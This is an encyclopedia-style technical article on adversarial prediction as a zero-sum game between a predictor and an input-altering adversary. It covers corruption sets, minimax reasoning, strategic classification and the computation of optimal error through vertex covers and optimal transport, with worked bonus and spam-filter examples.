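# Prediction from adversarially altered inputs as a zero-sum game

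## Altered inputs, prediction error and zero-sum games

Prediction from adversarially altered inputs is a problem in machine learning theory. A predictor must label an input (as spam or not spam, for example) after an adversary has had the chance to alter it. The adversary works within known limits and wants the predictor to be wrong. Each error is a loss for the predictor and an equal gain for the adversary, so the two are playing a zero-sum game. The value of the game is the lowest error rate that any predictor can guarantee.

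Feige, Mansour and Schapire (2015), in *Learning and inference in the presence of corrupted inputs*, introduce the problem with a company that awards bonuses. A program decides from a list of each employee's attributes whether that employee deserves one. Someone with an interest in the result, perhaps a manager with friends on the staff or a trade union, can alter the attributes slightly, for example by rounding the reported hours up or down or exaggerating an employee's part in a finished project. The program receives only the altered record, but its decision should still be right for the true one.

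A closely related paper, *Robust Probabilistic Inference* by Mansour, Rubinstein and Tennenholtz (2015), appeared in the same year. Mansour describes its motivating cases as spam detection, where spammers try to fool the filter, and failure detection. Hardware failures aren't deliberate, so the adversary there represents an engineer's decision to prepare for the worst possible failure. Feige and colleagues defend the worst-case assumption on the grounds that it fits malicious people and that a guarantee against the worst alteration also holds against milder ones.

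### Inputs, corruption sets and two kinds of error

The clean input x is an employee's true record, drawn from a data distribution D, which determines how often each record occurs. Each clean input has one correct label f(x), equal to 1 if the employee deserves a bonus and 0 otherwise. The adversary sees x and turns it into a received input z, and the predictor sees only z.

The corruption set ρ(x) contains every input the adversary can turn x into. If a manager can round 37 hours to 35 or 40, then ρ(x) contains the records with 35 and 40 hours and also the original record, since an adversary can normally leave an input alone. From here on, x belongs to ρ(x) unless stated otherwise. Feige and colleagues assume that the predictor is given ρ but isn't told how the adversary altered a particular record, if at all. They also assume that there are finitely many inputs and that each corruption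 set has at most m members.

Given z, the predictor outputs h(z), the probability it assigns to label 1. Its loss is |h(z) − f(x)|. If the employee deserves a bonus and h(z) is 0.7, the loss is 0.3, which is also the chance of a wrong answer if the predictor picks label 1 with probability 0.7 and label 0 otherwise.

Averaging this loss over employees gives two different figures. The clean error is the predictor's expected error when the adversary changes nothing. The worst-case error is its expected error when the adversary picks the most harmful received input for each clean input. In symbols, with x drawn from D:

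clean error of h = E[ |h(x) − f(x)| ]

worst-case error of h = L(h) = E[ max over z in ρ(x) of |h(z) − f(x)| ]

The maximum is inside the expectation because the adversary chooses separately for each employee, after seeing the true record. Since x is in ρ(x), the worst-case error is at least as high as the clean error.

These definitions don't depend on any distance between x and z. Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour (2018) emphasize this in *Improved Generalization Bounds for Adversarially Robust Learning*, where they extend the model so that the adversary may even map an input into a different space, provided that it has finitely many options. A corruption set can therefore contain an e-mail with any one word replaced by a synonym, or a set of sensor readings with one channel blank, without any need to compare the sizes of the two changes.

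Work on adversarial examples, the slightly altered inputs that make a trained classifier go wrong, usually limits the distance between the original and altered inputs. In the version that Attias and colleagues compare with their own, the adversary may change each coordinate of x (each pixel of a picture, for instance) by at most a fixed amount r. This is the special case in which ρ(x) is a ball of radius r around x. A ball in continuous space has infinitely many members. A digital picture has only finitely many pixel values, so its ball is finite, but it can still be very large. If the adversary can shift a pixel's brightness by up to 8 levels either way, each pixel has up to 17 possible values, and a picture of 28 by 28 pixels has up to 17^784 altered versions. This size matters for any guarantee that weakens as corruption sets grow.

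### A two-by-two game

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is always the other's loss, so a single number can describe each outcome. Here that number is the expected count of errors, which the adversary wants high and the predictor wants low. A player can use a pure strategy, which is a definite choice of what to do, or a mixed strategy, which picks among pure strategies at random with set probabilities.

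Suppose a firm has 100 employees and only two rules for awarding a bonus. The hours rule uses recorded hours, and the project rule uses recorded contributions to projects. Forty employees deserve a bonus and would get it under either rule if their records were accurate. For each of them, a hostile manager can understate either the hours or the contributions, but not both. He cannot alter the records of the other 60, on which the hours rule makes 10 errors and the project rule makes 20. If he treats all forty alike, the errors are as follows.

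| | Firm uses the hours rule | Firm uses the project rule |
|---|---|---|
| Manager understates hours | 50 | 20 |
| Manager understates contributions | 10 | 60 |

The table leaves out the manager's option of doing nothing, which gives 10 errors under the hours rule and 20 under the project rule. These are the two rules' clean errors, and the manager never does better by choosing this option.

With pure strategies, the firm's safest choice is the hours rule, which makes at most 50 errors. The manager's safest choice is to understate hours, which produces at least 20 errors. That leaves a gap of 30 between the maximum the firm can guarantee and the minimum the manager can force.

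Mixed strategies close the gap. Suppose the firm uses the hours rule with probability p. The expected number of errors is 50p + 20(1 − p) = 20 + 30p if the manager understates hours, and 10p + 60(1 − p) = 60 − 50p if he understates contributions. The first expression rises with p and the second falls, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal, at p = 1/2, when both are 35.

Now let the manager understate hours with probability q. The hours rule makes 50q + 10(1 − q) errors on average, or 10 + 40q, and the project rule makes 20q + 60(1 − q), or 60 − 40q. These are equal at q = 5/8, and again both are 35. The firm can hold the errors down to 35 and the manager can force 35, so 35 errors in 100 is the value of the game. That the two figures meet is no accident of these numbers: the minimax theorem guarantees it for every finite zero-sum game. (In the full model the manager chooses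 separately for each employee, so he does not even need to randomise. If he understates the hours of 25 employees and the contributions of the other 15, either rule makes exactly 35 errors.)

If the firm tosses a fair coin to choose between the rules, its clean error is 15% and its worst-case error is 35%. The hours rule alone has a lower clean error, 10%, but a higher worst-case error, 50%. A firm that tested its rules only on true records would pick the hours rule and risk that 50% error. The coin toss can help even if the manager knows about it, but only if he can't see the result before he acts.

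The 35% also depends on which prediction rules the firm may use. A rule that used hours and contributions together might well beat both of these, and allowing it could lower the value but never raise it. The optimal error, the smallest worst-case error that any allowed predictor can guarantee, therefore depends on the set of allowed predictors as well as on the corruption sets.

### How this differs from noisy training data

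Learning theory has several older models of noise, and in most of them the noise affects the training examples. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe the main ones in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* In random classification noise, each training label flips independently with some probability η below 1/2. This is the benign case because the noise affects all examples in the same way, and many efficient algorithms can be adapted to reach high accuracy despite it.

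Malicious noise is harsher, because an adversary gains control of each training example with independent probability η and can replace it with anything. Under nasty noise, the adversary sees the whole training set before choosing which examples to corrupt, but the number of corrupted examples is still random, averaging a fraction η of the set. Both models closely resemble data poisoning, in which an attacker plants bad examples in a system's training data. Blanc and colleagues note that η essentially sets a lower limit on the error that any learning algorithm can achieve in these adversarial models.

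In the game with corruption sets, by contrast, the training examples are clean and the adversary alters the inputs at test time. It may alter every test input, but only within that input's corruption set, whereas the malicious adversary can do anything to the few examples it gets. For example, a spammer who rewords his messages after a filter has gone into service is playing this game, while one who slips mislabelled messages into the filter's training archive is poisoning the data.

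The noise rate therefore does not determine the minimum error rate. An adversary who alters every input may cause no errors if a predictor free to use any rule can still determine the label from each received input. Errors that no amount of clean training data can eliminate begin with erasure, when inputs with different labels can become the same received input.

### Where the formulation came from

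*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated classification as a game before the 2015 papers did. Its motivating example was spam filters, which worked well until spammers learned to insert innocent words and break up suspicious ones with stray punctuation. In this game the adversary can alter only malicious inputs, so the corruption set of an innocent message contains only the message itself. Each change reduces the adversary's utility.

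That game is not zero-sum in general. A spammer profits when spam gets through but gains nothing when the filter blocks an honest message, an error that harms the filter's owner. Dalvi and colleagues considered a version in which changing one input into another either has unit cost or is impossible, which comes close to a corruption set. They stated, without printing the proof, that this version always has an equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by departing alone) and that an algorithm can find it in time polynomial in the number of inputs. However, they thought equilibria were generally impractical to compute, and instead worked out the adversary's best reply to a filter built without an adversary in mind, and then the filter's best reply to that.

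A zero-sum model ignores the adversary's costs and motives, so its guarantee holds against any adversary with the same corruption sets. The model is somewhat pessimistic, since a real spammer will not garble a message so badly that it no longer sells anything. A modeller can reduce this pessimism by leaving such useless messages out of ρ(x).

A similar reply applies to Lowd and Meek's objection in *Adversarial Learning*. They called it unrealistic to assume, as earlier work had, that the attacker knows the classifier perfectly. The worst-case error describes an adversary who knows the predictor's strategy, but one who knows less can do no more harm, so the guarantee is cautious but still true.

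A second line of work dealt with missing attributes. In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) studied the risk that a classifier relies too heavily on one feature, which then disappears when a sensor fails. They modeled the problem as a game, used quadratic programming to build classifiers that were optimally robust to the worst-case deletion of features, and tested them on spam and handwritten digits. *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features* addressed the same kind of problem, which it called "classification-time noise". According to Attias and colleagues, this line of work was about linear classifiers and missing attributes. The 2015 model of Feige and colleagues allowed arbitrary corruption sets and any class of predictors, and *Robust Inference for Multiclass Classification* (2018) later extended the game to more than two labels.

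The two 2015 papers differ in when the adversary must commit. In Mansour and colleagues' game, the adversary picks one of m modification rules, such as "round all hours down", before the clean input is drawn at random. In Feige and colleagues' game, it sees the clean input first and can alter each one differently. Mansour's invited talk *Robust Learning and Inference* presented these as two variants of one model.

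Choosing later makes the adversary much stronger. Describing this adversary with rules fixed in advance would require a separate rule for every way of assigning an alteration to every input. With m options per input and |X| clean inputs, that is m^|X| rules, or more than a million for two options and 20 inputs. Feige and colleagues accept that the extra power may raise the error rate, in exchange for covering situations in which the adversary sees what it is altering.

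## The order of play and the definition of the optimal error

The worst-case error L(h) of a predictor h uses the stronger of these two adversaries, who sees each clean input before altering it. The optimal error is the smallest L(h) that any allowed predictor can reach, so it depends only on the data, the labels, the corruption sets and the set of allowed predictors. Feige and colleagues call a predictor ε-optimal if its worst-case error is at most ε above this minimum.

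They define the minimum for two sets of predictors. In what they call the inference setting, the predictor may be any function from received inputs to probabilities, and the optimal error is

L* = min over all h of L(h)

In their learning setting, there is a class H of deterministic rules (all linear classifiers, say), each of which answers 0 or 1 to every received input. The predictor may use one rule from H or draw one at random with set probabilities, and the optimal error is

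error* = min over all mixtures h of rules in H of L(h)

Limiting the class can only raise the optimum. For a mixture, h(z) is the total probability of the rules that answer 1 at z, so every mixture is one of the functions that compete for L*. A minimum over part of a set can't be lower than the minimum over the whole set. A single rule is in turn a mixture with all its probability in one place, which gives

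L* ≤ error* ≤ lowest worst-case error of a single rule in H

A richer class of rules would help if error* is high and L* is low, but no class will help if L* itself is high.

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which all three numbers differ. Half of the inputs are negative and lie at the point 0 on a line. The other half are positive and lie at −1 or 1, equally often. The adversary can move any input by at most 1. The class H has two rules. The left rule labels an input positive only if it lies to the left of −1/2, and the right rule only if it lies to the right of 1/2. Each rule has a clean error of 1/4 because it misclassifies one of the two positive groups.

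Either rule alone has a worst-case error of 1. Against the left rule, the adversary moves the negative inputs to −1 and the positive ones to 0, and every answer is wrong. Choosing between the rules with a fair coin lowers the worst-case error to 3/4. Both rules still get the positive inputs wrong, since they answer "negative" at 0, but the adversary has to move each negative input either left or right, and each move makes only one of the rules wrong. A predictor outside H can do better by always answering "negative", which is wrong half the time whatever the adversary does. No predictor has a lower worst-case error, because the adversary can move every input to 0. So L* is 1/2 and error* is 3/4.

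### Why neither side gains by committing second

The definition of L(h) makes the predictor commit first. The adversary then looks for the worst received input. One could also reverse the order and have the adversary announce how it will alter every input before the predictor replies. Moving second never hurts, because the second player can adapt to what the first has done. If V(P, Q) is the expected error when the adversary plays P and the predictor plays Q, then always

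max over P of min over Q of V(P, Q) ≤ min over Q of max over P of V(P, Q)

In the game between the firm and the manager, the left side was 20 errors and the right side was 50 when only pure strategies were allowed. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 shows that the two sides are equal under three premises, each of which matters here.

One premise of the theorem is that both players have finitely many pure strategies. Feige and colleagues' model meets this condition, since a pure strategy for the adversary picks one member of ρ(x) for each of finitely many clean inputs, and a deterministic predictor picks a label for each of finitely many received inputs. The theorem can fail when players have infinitely many pure strategies. Suppose two players each name a whole number and the higher number wins. Whoever chooses second can win, and choosing at random doesn't help the first player,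 because for any random way of choosing a number, some number is high enough to beat it almost every time.

An adversary who can move a picture anywhere within a ball in continuous space also has infinitely many options, so that case needs a separate proof, which Meunier and colleagues give. They assume that closed balls are compact, as in ordinary Euclidean space, and that the loss is bounded and upper semi-continuous. The error count meets these conditions on the loss for continuous classifiers if ties count as errors. Under these assumptions, the value is again the same whichever player moves first. The adversary has an optimal strategy, but the predictor may only be able to get arbitrarily close to the value without reaching it.

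The theorem also assumes that both players can mix and that neither sees the other's draw. *Learning Randomized Algorithms with Transformers* (2024) calls such an adversary "oblivious", meaning that it knows the predictor's algorithm and probabilities but not the random outcome. If the manager could see how the firm's coin landed, he would cause 50 errors under the hours rule and 60 under the project rule, for an average of 55. The firm would then do better to use the hours rule every time.

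Finally, the expected loss must be linear in each player's probabilities. For an input with label 0 the loss is h(z), and for one with label 1 it is 1 − h(z). Both are straight-line functions of h(z), which is itself a sum of the predictor's probabilities. Feige and colleagues write this out with a matrix M_x for each clean input x. It has one row for each z in ρ(x) and one column for each rule in H, with a 1 where the rule gets the label wrong and a 0 elsewhere. Let P_x be the adversary's probabilities for the rows and Q the predictor's probabilities for the columns. The expected error on x is then P_xᵀ M_x Q, and the derivation takes three lines:

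error* = min over Q of E[ max over P_x of P_xᵀ M_x Q ]

= min over Q of max over P of E[ P_xᵀ M_x Q ]

= max over P of min over Q of E[ P_xᵀ M_x Q ]

The first line lets the adversary choose a distribution over received inputs instead of a single one, which doesn't change the maximum because an average can't exceed its largest term. In the next line, P is the list of distributions P_x, and the maximum can move outside the expectation because the adversary chooses each P_x separately. The last line applies the minimax theorem. The same steps work for L* because any function h is a mixture of deterministic rules, obtained by drawing a threshold uniformly between 0 and 1 and answering 1 wherever h(z) exceeds it.

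The last line also gives the optimal error a second meaning. Once the adversary has committed to P, the predictor faces an ordinary prediction problem, in which received inputs and labels have a fixed joint distribution:

D_P(z, y) = sum of P_x(z) D(x) over all x with f(x) = y and z in ρ(x)

A predictor free to use any rule does best by giving the likelier label at each z, so it errs with the probability of the less likely one:

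L* = max over P of the sum over z of min( D_P(z, 0), D_P(z, 1) )

The optimal error is therefore the lowest achievable error on the hardest ordinary prediction problem that the adversary can create. The worst-case error of any predictor is an upper limit on the optimal error, and the error of the best reply to any adversary strategy is a lower limit. A proposed predictor and adversary strategy are both optimal if these two limits are equal. In the example on the line, "always answer negative" gave an upper limit of 1/2 and "move everything to 0" gave a lower limit of 1/2, so both are optimal.

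### A predictor confined to single rules

Suppose the predictor in that example must announce either the left rule or the right rule and can't toss a coin. The lowest error it can guarantee is then 1. If the adversary has to commit first instead, the largest error it can force is 3/4, which it achieves by moving all positive inputs to 0 and tossing a coin to send each negative input left or right. Either player now gains 1/4 by moving second.

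The adversary needs its coin when it moves first. If it always moved the negative inputs to the right, the predictor would reply with the left rule and make errors on only half of the inputs. When the adversary moves second, it doesn't need to randomize, because against a known predictor some fixed alteration of each input is at least as harmful as any random one. Likewise, when the predictor moves second, some single rule does as well as the best mixture against the known adversary, so allowing mixtures leaves the error at 3/4. When the predictor moves first, allowing mixtures lowers the error from 1 to 3/4.

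A trained classifier is usually one deterministic rule, so its worst-case error can be above error* even if training has found the best rule in the class. Meunier and colleagues tested for this gap in a two-dimensional version of their example, using ten random linear classifiers. The best mixture beat the best single classifier once the adversary could move a point by more than 2. With neural networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, their mixtures were a little over one percentage point more accurate under attack than a single adversarially trained network. They kept the better of two runs for each set-up and warned that it was hard to draw precise conclusions, so this is weak evidence about the size of the gap.

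A convex loss over a convex set of classifiers provably closes the gap between the two orders of play without randomising over classifiers. Counting errors isn't a convex loss, though, and earlier proofs show that no convex loss is a good substitute for it in the adversarial setting. If the predictor may use any rule, one deterministic rule is enough to reach the optimum with two labels, but with three it may have to randomise, as *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) illustrates.

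### An adversary who chooses before the input is drawn

By the minimax theorem, the optimal error is the same whichever player commits to a strategy first. The theorem does not cover whether the adversary acts before or after chance draws the clean input, and that order can change the optimal error a great deal.

One example has two equally likely clean inputs, x0 with label 0 and x1 with label 1. The adversary has two modification rules and, contrary to the usual convention, must alter every input.

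| | x0 becomes | x1 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | s | t |
| Rule 2 | u | s |

A predictor who receives t or u knows the label. The input s is ambiguous, so the predictor only has to choose the probability a of answering 1 at s.

An early-choosing adversary picks a rule before it knows which input will come up. Under rule 1, the predictor can err only if chance draws x0, so the error is a/2. Under rule 2 it can err only on x1, and the error is (1 − a)/2. The larger of the two is smallest at a = 1/2, where both are 1/4. The adversary can force this much by tossing a fair coin between its rules. Then s comes from x0 with probability 1/4 and from x1 with probability 1/4, and whatever the predictor answers at s, it is wrong a quarter of the time overall. The optimal error is 1/4. (The predictor needs its coin as well, since a fixed answer at s would let the adversary force 1/2.)

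An adversary that chooses late sees the input before picking a rule. It uses rule 1 on x0 and rule 2 on x1, so the predictor always receives s and learns nothing from it. The error is a/2 + (1 − a)/2 = 1/2 for every a. The optimal error has therefore doubled and equals the base-rate error, which is the error of always predicting the most common label.

What held the early adversary back is that each rule ties the fate of one input to that of the other. The rule that hides x0 behind s gives x1 away as t. In general, with r standing for a rule, the two optimal errors are

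early: min over h of max over r of E[ |h(r(x)) − f(x)| ]

late: min over h of E[ max over r of |h(r(x)) − f(x)| ]

An average of maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the averages, so the late adversary's optimal error is at least as high.

Translating the late adversary into an early one takes m^|X| fixed plans, one for every way of assigning an alteration to every input. In the example that makes 2² = 4:

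| Plan | x0 becomes | x1 becomes | Error when h(s) = a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 for both | s | t | a/2 |
| Rule 2 for both | u | s | (1 − a)/2 |
| Rule 1 for x0, rule 2 for x1 | s | s | 1/2 |
| Rule 2 for x0, rule 1 for x1 | u | t | 0 |

An early adversary with all four plans can force an error of 1/2, exactly like the late one.

The translation is correct but requires a lot of computation. For the game with the early adversary, Mansour describes a near-optimal method whose running time is polynomial in the number of observations and the number of modification rules, given a procedure for ordinary Bayesian inference. That guarantee is of little use when there are m^|X| rules. Feige and colleagues avoid listing all the rules by keeping a separate matrix for each clean input. With two options and 20 inputs, the matrices have 40 rows in total, while the full list would have more than a million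 rules.

The right version depends on what the adversary knows when it acts. A sensor fault that rounds every reading corresponds to an early choice, while a manager who edits records one at a time chooses late. Below, the adversary chooses late unless stated otherwise.

### Adversaries with aims of their own

Both versions assume that the adversary gains exactly what the predictor loses. Few real attackers want errors for their own sake, and much research starts from that objection.

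In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) consider people who alter their own data to get a better decision. For example, if a school admits pupils partly by the number of books at home, parents may buy books that no one reads. In their game, a "Jury" publishes a classifier f with outputs 1 (accept) and −1 (reject). A "Contestant" with data x then changes it to the y that maximizes f(y) − c(x, y), where c is the cost of the change. Moving from rejection to acceptance raises f by 2, so the Contestant makes a change only if it costs less than 2. *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2026) still uses a best response of this kind.

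Hardt and colleagues find zero-sum games a poor fit for this situation because both sides often want the same result. For example, a good student and a good college both gain when the college admits the student. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) states more precisely that if everyone wants a positive label, manipulation harms the learner only on people whose correct label is negative.

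In the bonus example, ignoring this can lead to more errors. Suppose employees edit their own records and there is no hostile manager. None of the forty who deserve a bonus would understate their hours, and nobody can alter the other sixty records, so the hours rule makes 10 errors in 100. The coin toss, which is optimal against the manager, makes 15.

Security researchers object instead that attacks bring both rewards and penalties. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, call the worst-case assumption "overly pessimistic in practice". In their game, an attacker earns a reward that depends on the attack and incurs a fixed penalty if the defender detects it. The defender loses what the attacker gains and is also penalized for false alarms on normal users, so the payoffs don't sum to zero.

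Dritsoula and colleagues nevertheless solve their game by converting it to a zero-sum one. The defender's loss from false alarms depends on the classifier and on normal users, and the attacker can't influence it. Adding this loss to his payoff therefore makes the game zero-sum without changing his ranking of attacks. The defender's equilibrium strategy then guarantees her at least her equilibrium payoff, whatever the attacker does. The conversion requires that the attacker keep his reward when caught and that detection lower his payoff by as much as it raises hers. Dritsoula and colleagues note that a spam filter doesn't fit, because a spammer gets no reward from a message that the filter catches.

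Attackers' costs can also change the answer. *Nonzero-sum Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Games* (Yasodharan and Loiseau, 2019) studies a defender who sees n random observations and must decide whether they come from a normal user or an attacker. The attacker chooses the distribution of his observations from a given set. Each distribution has a cost, and one costs less than all the others. Under certain conditions on how far normal behaviour is from the possible attacks, the defender's error shrinks with n as fast as if the least costly attack were the only one. Intuitively, with enough observations the attacker is nearly certain to be caught, so he has little reason to choose a more costly disguise. A minimax analysis would prepare the defender for the best disguise regardless of its cost. The nonzero-sum model is more realistic, but it lacks the convenient properties of zero-sum games, and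 Yasodharan and Loiseau can't compute its equilibrium explicitly.

The zero-sum guarantee answers all these objections because it doesn't depend on what the adversary wants. An adversary that must choose z from ρ(x) can cause an expected error of at most L(h), which for an optimal predictor is the value of the game. *Adversaries with Incentives* (Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld, 2024), which proposes a strategic alternative to the zero-sum model, states the same relation as a chain of inequalities. If attackers gain nothing from correct predictions, the lowest achievable error on clean inputs is at most that against attackers with a given set of aims, which is at most that against an adversary who welcomes any error.

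The costs in Hardt and colleagues' game also define a corruption set, which contains x and every y that costs less than 2 to reach. Worst-case reasoning is used in strategic classification too. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) describes a training method that replaces each reported point with the worst original point it could have come from.

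This is only an upper bound on the errors of a predictor built for the worst case. A classifier trained without an adversary in mind may exceed it. A predictor that exploits real attackers' aims may have a much lower error than the optimal error, as the hours rule did with self-interested employees.

A predictor that achieves the bound is too cautious whenever the real opponent is milder than the worst case. Ehrenberg and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10 with a standard image network. The network classified 79.8% of unaltered pictures correctly when trained against worst-case alterations, compared with 93.1% when trained on clean pictures. The gap of 13.3 points partly reflects the limits of the training method, because trained networks are not optimal predictors. *Learning Against Nature* (2026) finds a related problem in belief formation, where someone who guards against the least helpful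 source of data learns too slowly from informative data.

Under worst-case attack, the network trained on clean pictures got 0.0% right, while the one trained for the worst case got 45.5%. Ehrenberg and colleagues tried an intermediate approach, training against attackers with assumed aims, for example attackers who gain only from drastic confusions such as a dog labelled as a truck. When the assumption was right, accuracy under attack rose from 67.4% to 73.4%, and accuracy on clean pictures rose from 79.8% to 85.1%. Against an adversary who would accept any error, the same network got only 33.4% right, about 12 points less than the one trained for the worst case.

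## Calculating the optimal error with two labels

L* is the optimal error of a predictor that may use any rule. Finding it by trying every adversary strategy would take far too long. Feige and colleagues proved that with two labels, L* is the solution to a standard graph problem, which can be solved much faster.

### Building the conflict graph

The conflict graph, which Feige and colleagues call the interference graph, has a vertex for each clean input x, weighted by its probability D(x). Inputs with label 0 go on the left and inputs with label 1 on the right. An edge joins a left vertex x0 to a right vertex x1 if ρ(x0) and ρ(x1) share a member, which means the adversary can turn both into the same received input.

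Two inputs with the same label never conflict, because confusing them causes no error. Every edge therefore runs between left and right, so the graph is bipartite, as the theorem requires.

For example, suppose a spam filter only ever receives six messages. Unlike a real spammer, the adversary can garble harmless messages as well as spam.

| Clean message | Correct label | Probability | Adversary can turn it into |
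|---|---|---|---|
| a | harmless | 0.40 | a, ad |
| b | harmless | 0.05 | b, bd, be |
| c | harmless | 0.25 | c |
| d | spam | 0.10 | d, ad, bd |
| e | spam | 0.15 | e, be |
| f | spam | 0.05 | f |

The garbled message "ad" could have started as a or d, "bd" as b or d, and "be" as b or e. The conflicts are therefore a–d, b–d and b–e, while c and f have none. A filter that always answers "harmless" is wrong on all spam, so the base-rate error is 0.30.

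### The error that an adversary can force

Consider a single conflict between x0 and x1, each with probability 0.1. The adversary turns both into the same received input z. If the predictor assigns probability h(z) to label 1, its expected error on the pair is 0.1 × h(z) + 0.1 × (1 − h(z)). This equals 0.1 for every h(z), so randomising does not reduce the error.

If all inputs are equally likely, the adversary can therefore look for a matching, which is a set of conflicts that have no input in common, and force one error per conflict. Unequal probabilities call for a fractional matching. This assigns each conflict a weight y(x0, x1) ≥ 0, and the weights on all of an input's conflicts may add up to no more than the input's own probability:

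sum of y(x, x′) over all x′ in conflict with x ≤ D(x)

The adversary converts these weights into a strategy. When it sees x, it chooses a conflicting input x′ with probability y(x, x′)/D(x) and sends x to a received input z that x and x′ share. It can use any leftover probability arbitrarily. Each conflict then sends probability y(x0, x1) from an input with label 0 and the same amount from an input with label 1 to the same z. As in the single conflict, this adds exactly y(x0, x1) to the predictor's error, whatever it answers. The adversary can therefore force an error of at least the total weight of the matching, so it should choose a matching with the largest total.

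### The error that a predictor can rule out

A vertex cover is a set S of inputs that includes at least one input from every conflict. The predictor can use any vertex cover to build a rule that makes errors only on the inputs in S.

Given a received input z, the predictor lists the clean inputs that could have become z and removes those in S. If any remain, they all have the same label, and the predictor answers with it. If none remain, it may give any answer. The remaining inputs must share a label because two inputs with different labels that could both become z form a conflict, and S, being a cover, contains at least one end of every conflict.

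If a clean input x is outside S, it stays on the predictor's list after the crossing out, whatever z the adversary turns it into. The predictor therefore answers with the label of x and is right. Errors can occur only on inputs in S, so the worst-case error is at most the total probability of S. The predictor does best by choosing a cover with the smallest total probability.

### Why the two amounts are equal

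No fractional matching can weigh more than a vertex cover. Every conflict has at least one end in the cover, so we can assign its matching weight to such an end. Each covered input then receives at most its own probability, so the total is at most the weight of the cover. This argument works in any graph, but in general the largest fractional matching can weigh less than the smallest cover. In a triangle whose vertices each have weight 1, for example, the largest fractional matching weighs 1.5 (0.5 on each edge) and the smallest cover weighs 2.

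In a bipartite graph, which has no triangles, the gap is always zero. One way to prove this uses a network of pipes. A pipe runs from a source to each label-0 input, and another runs from each label-1 input to a sink. Each of these pipes has a capacity equal to its input's probability. For every conflict, a pipe of unlimited capacity runs from the label-0 input to the label-1 input. Any flow from source to sink is a fractional matching, because the total flow through each input is at most that input's probability.

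A cut is a set of pipes whose removal stops the flow. A cut with finite capacity cannot include the unlimited pipes, so for each conflict it must include either the pipe into the label-0 input or the pipe out of the label-1 input. The inputs whose pipes are cut therefore form a vertex cover whose weight equals the cut's capacity. By the max-flow min-cut theorem, the largest flow equals the smallest capacity of any cut, so the largest fractional matching has the same weight as the smallest vertex cover.

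The adversary can force the weight of the matching and the predictor can hold the error down to the weight of the cover. Since these are equal,

L* = minimum weight of a vertex cover = maximum weight of a fractional matching

The predictor built from the cover gives a definite label to each received input, so some optimal predictor is deterministic. The adversary, however, may need to randomize. Suppose a spam message with probability 0.10 conflicts with two harmless messages of probability 0.05 each, through a different garbled version in each case. To force an error of 0.10, the adversary must use each version half the time, because always using the same one forces an error of only 0.05.

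With three or more labels, three inputs can each conflict with the other two, and the calculation needs a hypergraph, in which one edge can join more than two inputs.

### Solving the six-message game

A cover must include a or d, b or d, and b or e. The minimal covers are {b, d} with weight 0.15, {d, e} with weight 0.25 and {a, b} with weight 0.45. {b, d} has the lowest weight, so the optimal error is 0.15, half the base-rate error.

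The predictor crosses out b and d. At ad this leaves a, so it answers "harmless", and at be it leaves e, so it answers "spam". At bd nothing is left, so it can answer "spam". The rule also allows any answer at b and d, since both are crossed out, but only the correct label makes sense there, so the predictor labels every ungarbled message correctly. The adversary can then cause an error on b by turning it into be, and on d by turning it into ad. The worst-case error is 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15, although the clean error is zero.

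The adversary uses the matching with weight 0.10 on a–d, 0.05 on b–e and nothing on b–d. It always turns d into ad and b into be. It turns a into ad with probability 0.10/0.40 = 1/4 and e into be with probability 0.05/0.15 = 1/3, and otherwise leaves both alone. The predictor then faces this problem:

| Received message | Probability that it was harmless | Probability that it was spam | Lowest possible error |
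|---|---|---|---|
| ad | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| be | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| a | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| c | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| e | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| f | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |

The probabilities in the table are joint, so they add up to 1. No prediction rule has an error below 0.15 against the adversary's strategy, and the predictor's rule guarantees an error of at most 0.15, so both strategies are optimal.

Only some changes to the game affect the optimal error. If 0.05 of the probability moves from d to f, the optimal error falls to 0.10, because d is in the cover. Moving the same amount from a to c leaves it unchanged. If the adversary can no longer produce bd, the conflict b–d disappears, but this doesn't lower the optimal error either, because the matching doesn't include that conflict.

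### The optimal error as a transport cost

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, reached the same quantity from a different branch of mathematics. Optimal transport concerns the cheapest way to rearrange one probability distribution into another, given the cost of moving a unit of probability from any point to any other. Bhagoji and colleagues let a move from x to x′ cost 0 if the corruption sets of x and x′ overlap and 1 if they don't. If C is the lowest cost of moving the whole distribution of one class onto that of the other, and the classes are equally likely, then

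C = 1 − 2L*, or L* = (1 − C)/2

For finitely many inputs, this restates the matching theorem. Probability can move at zero cost only along conflicts, so the zero-cost moves form a fractional matching, and the minimum-cost plan makes this matching as large as possible. The factor of 2 appears because each class has probability 1 in its own distribution but only 1/2 in the data as a whole.

Suppose spam makes up half of all messages instead of 30%, with the proportions inside each class unchanged. Within their respective classes, d has probability 1/3 and b has probability 1/14. The minimum-cost plan moves 1/3 between a and d and 1/14 between b and e, a total of about 0.405, at zero cost. The remaining 0.595 is the plan's total cost. The optimal error is therefore (1 − 0.595)/2, or about 0.20, compared with a base-rate error of 0.50.

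In the original six messages, one class has more probability than the other, so a transport plan can only move the smaller class onto part of the larger. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, showed that under suitable assumptions this "unbalanced" transport cost still determines the optimal error. Of the 0.30 of spam, 0.15 can move onto harmless messages at zero cost, and the remaining 0.15 incurs a cost. In the finite case, the optimal error is the base-rate error minus this remaining part. The transport cost is therefore how much the predictor improves on always giving the most common label.

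The transport form also covers infinitely many inputs, under mild conditions on the corruption sets, and Bhagoji and colleagues proved that some deterministic predictor still attains the optimum. The transport form also allows a clean input to have either label at random. Such an input appears in both classes and can be matched with itself without any alteration, so it adds to the error even if the adversary does nothing.

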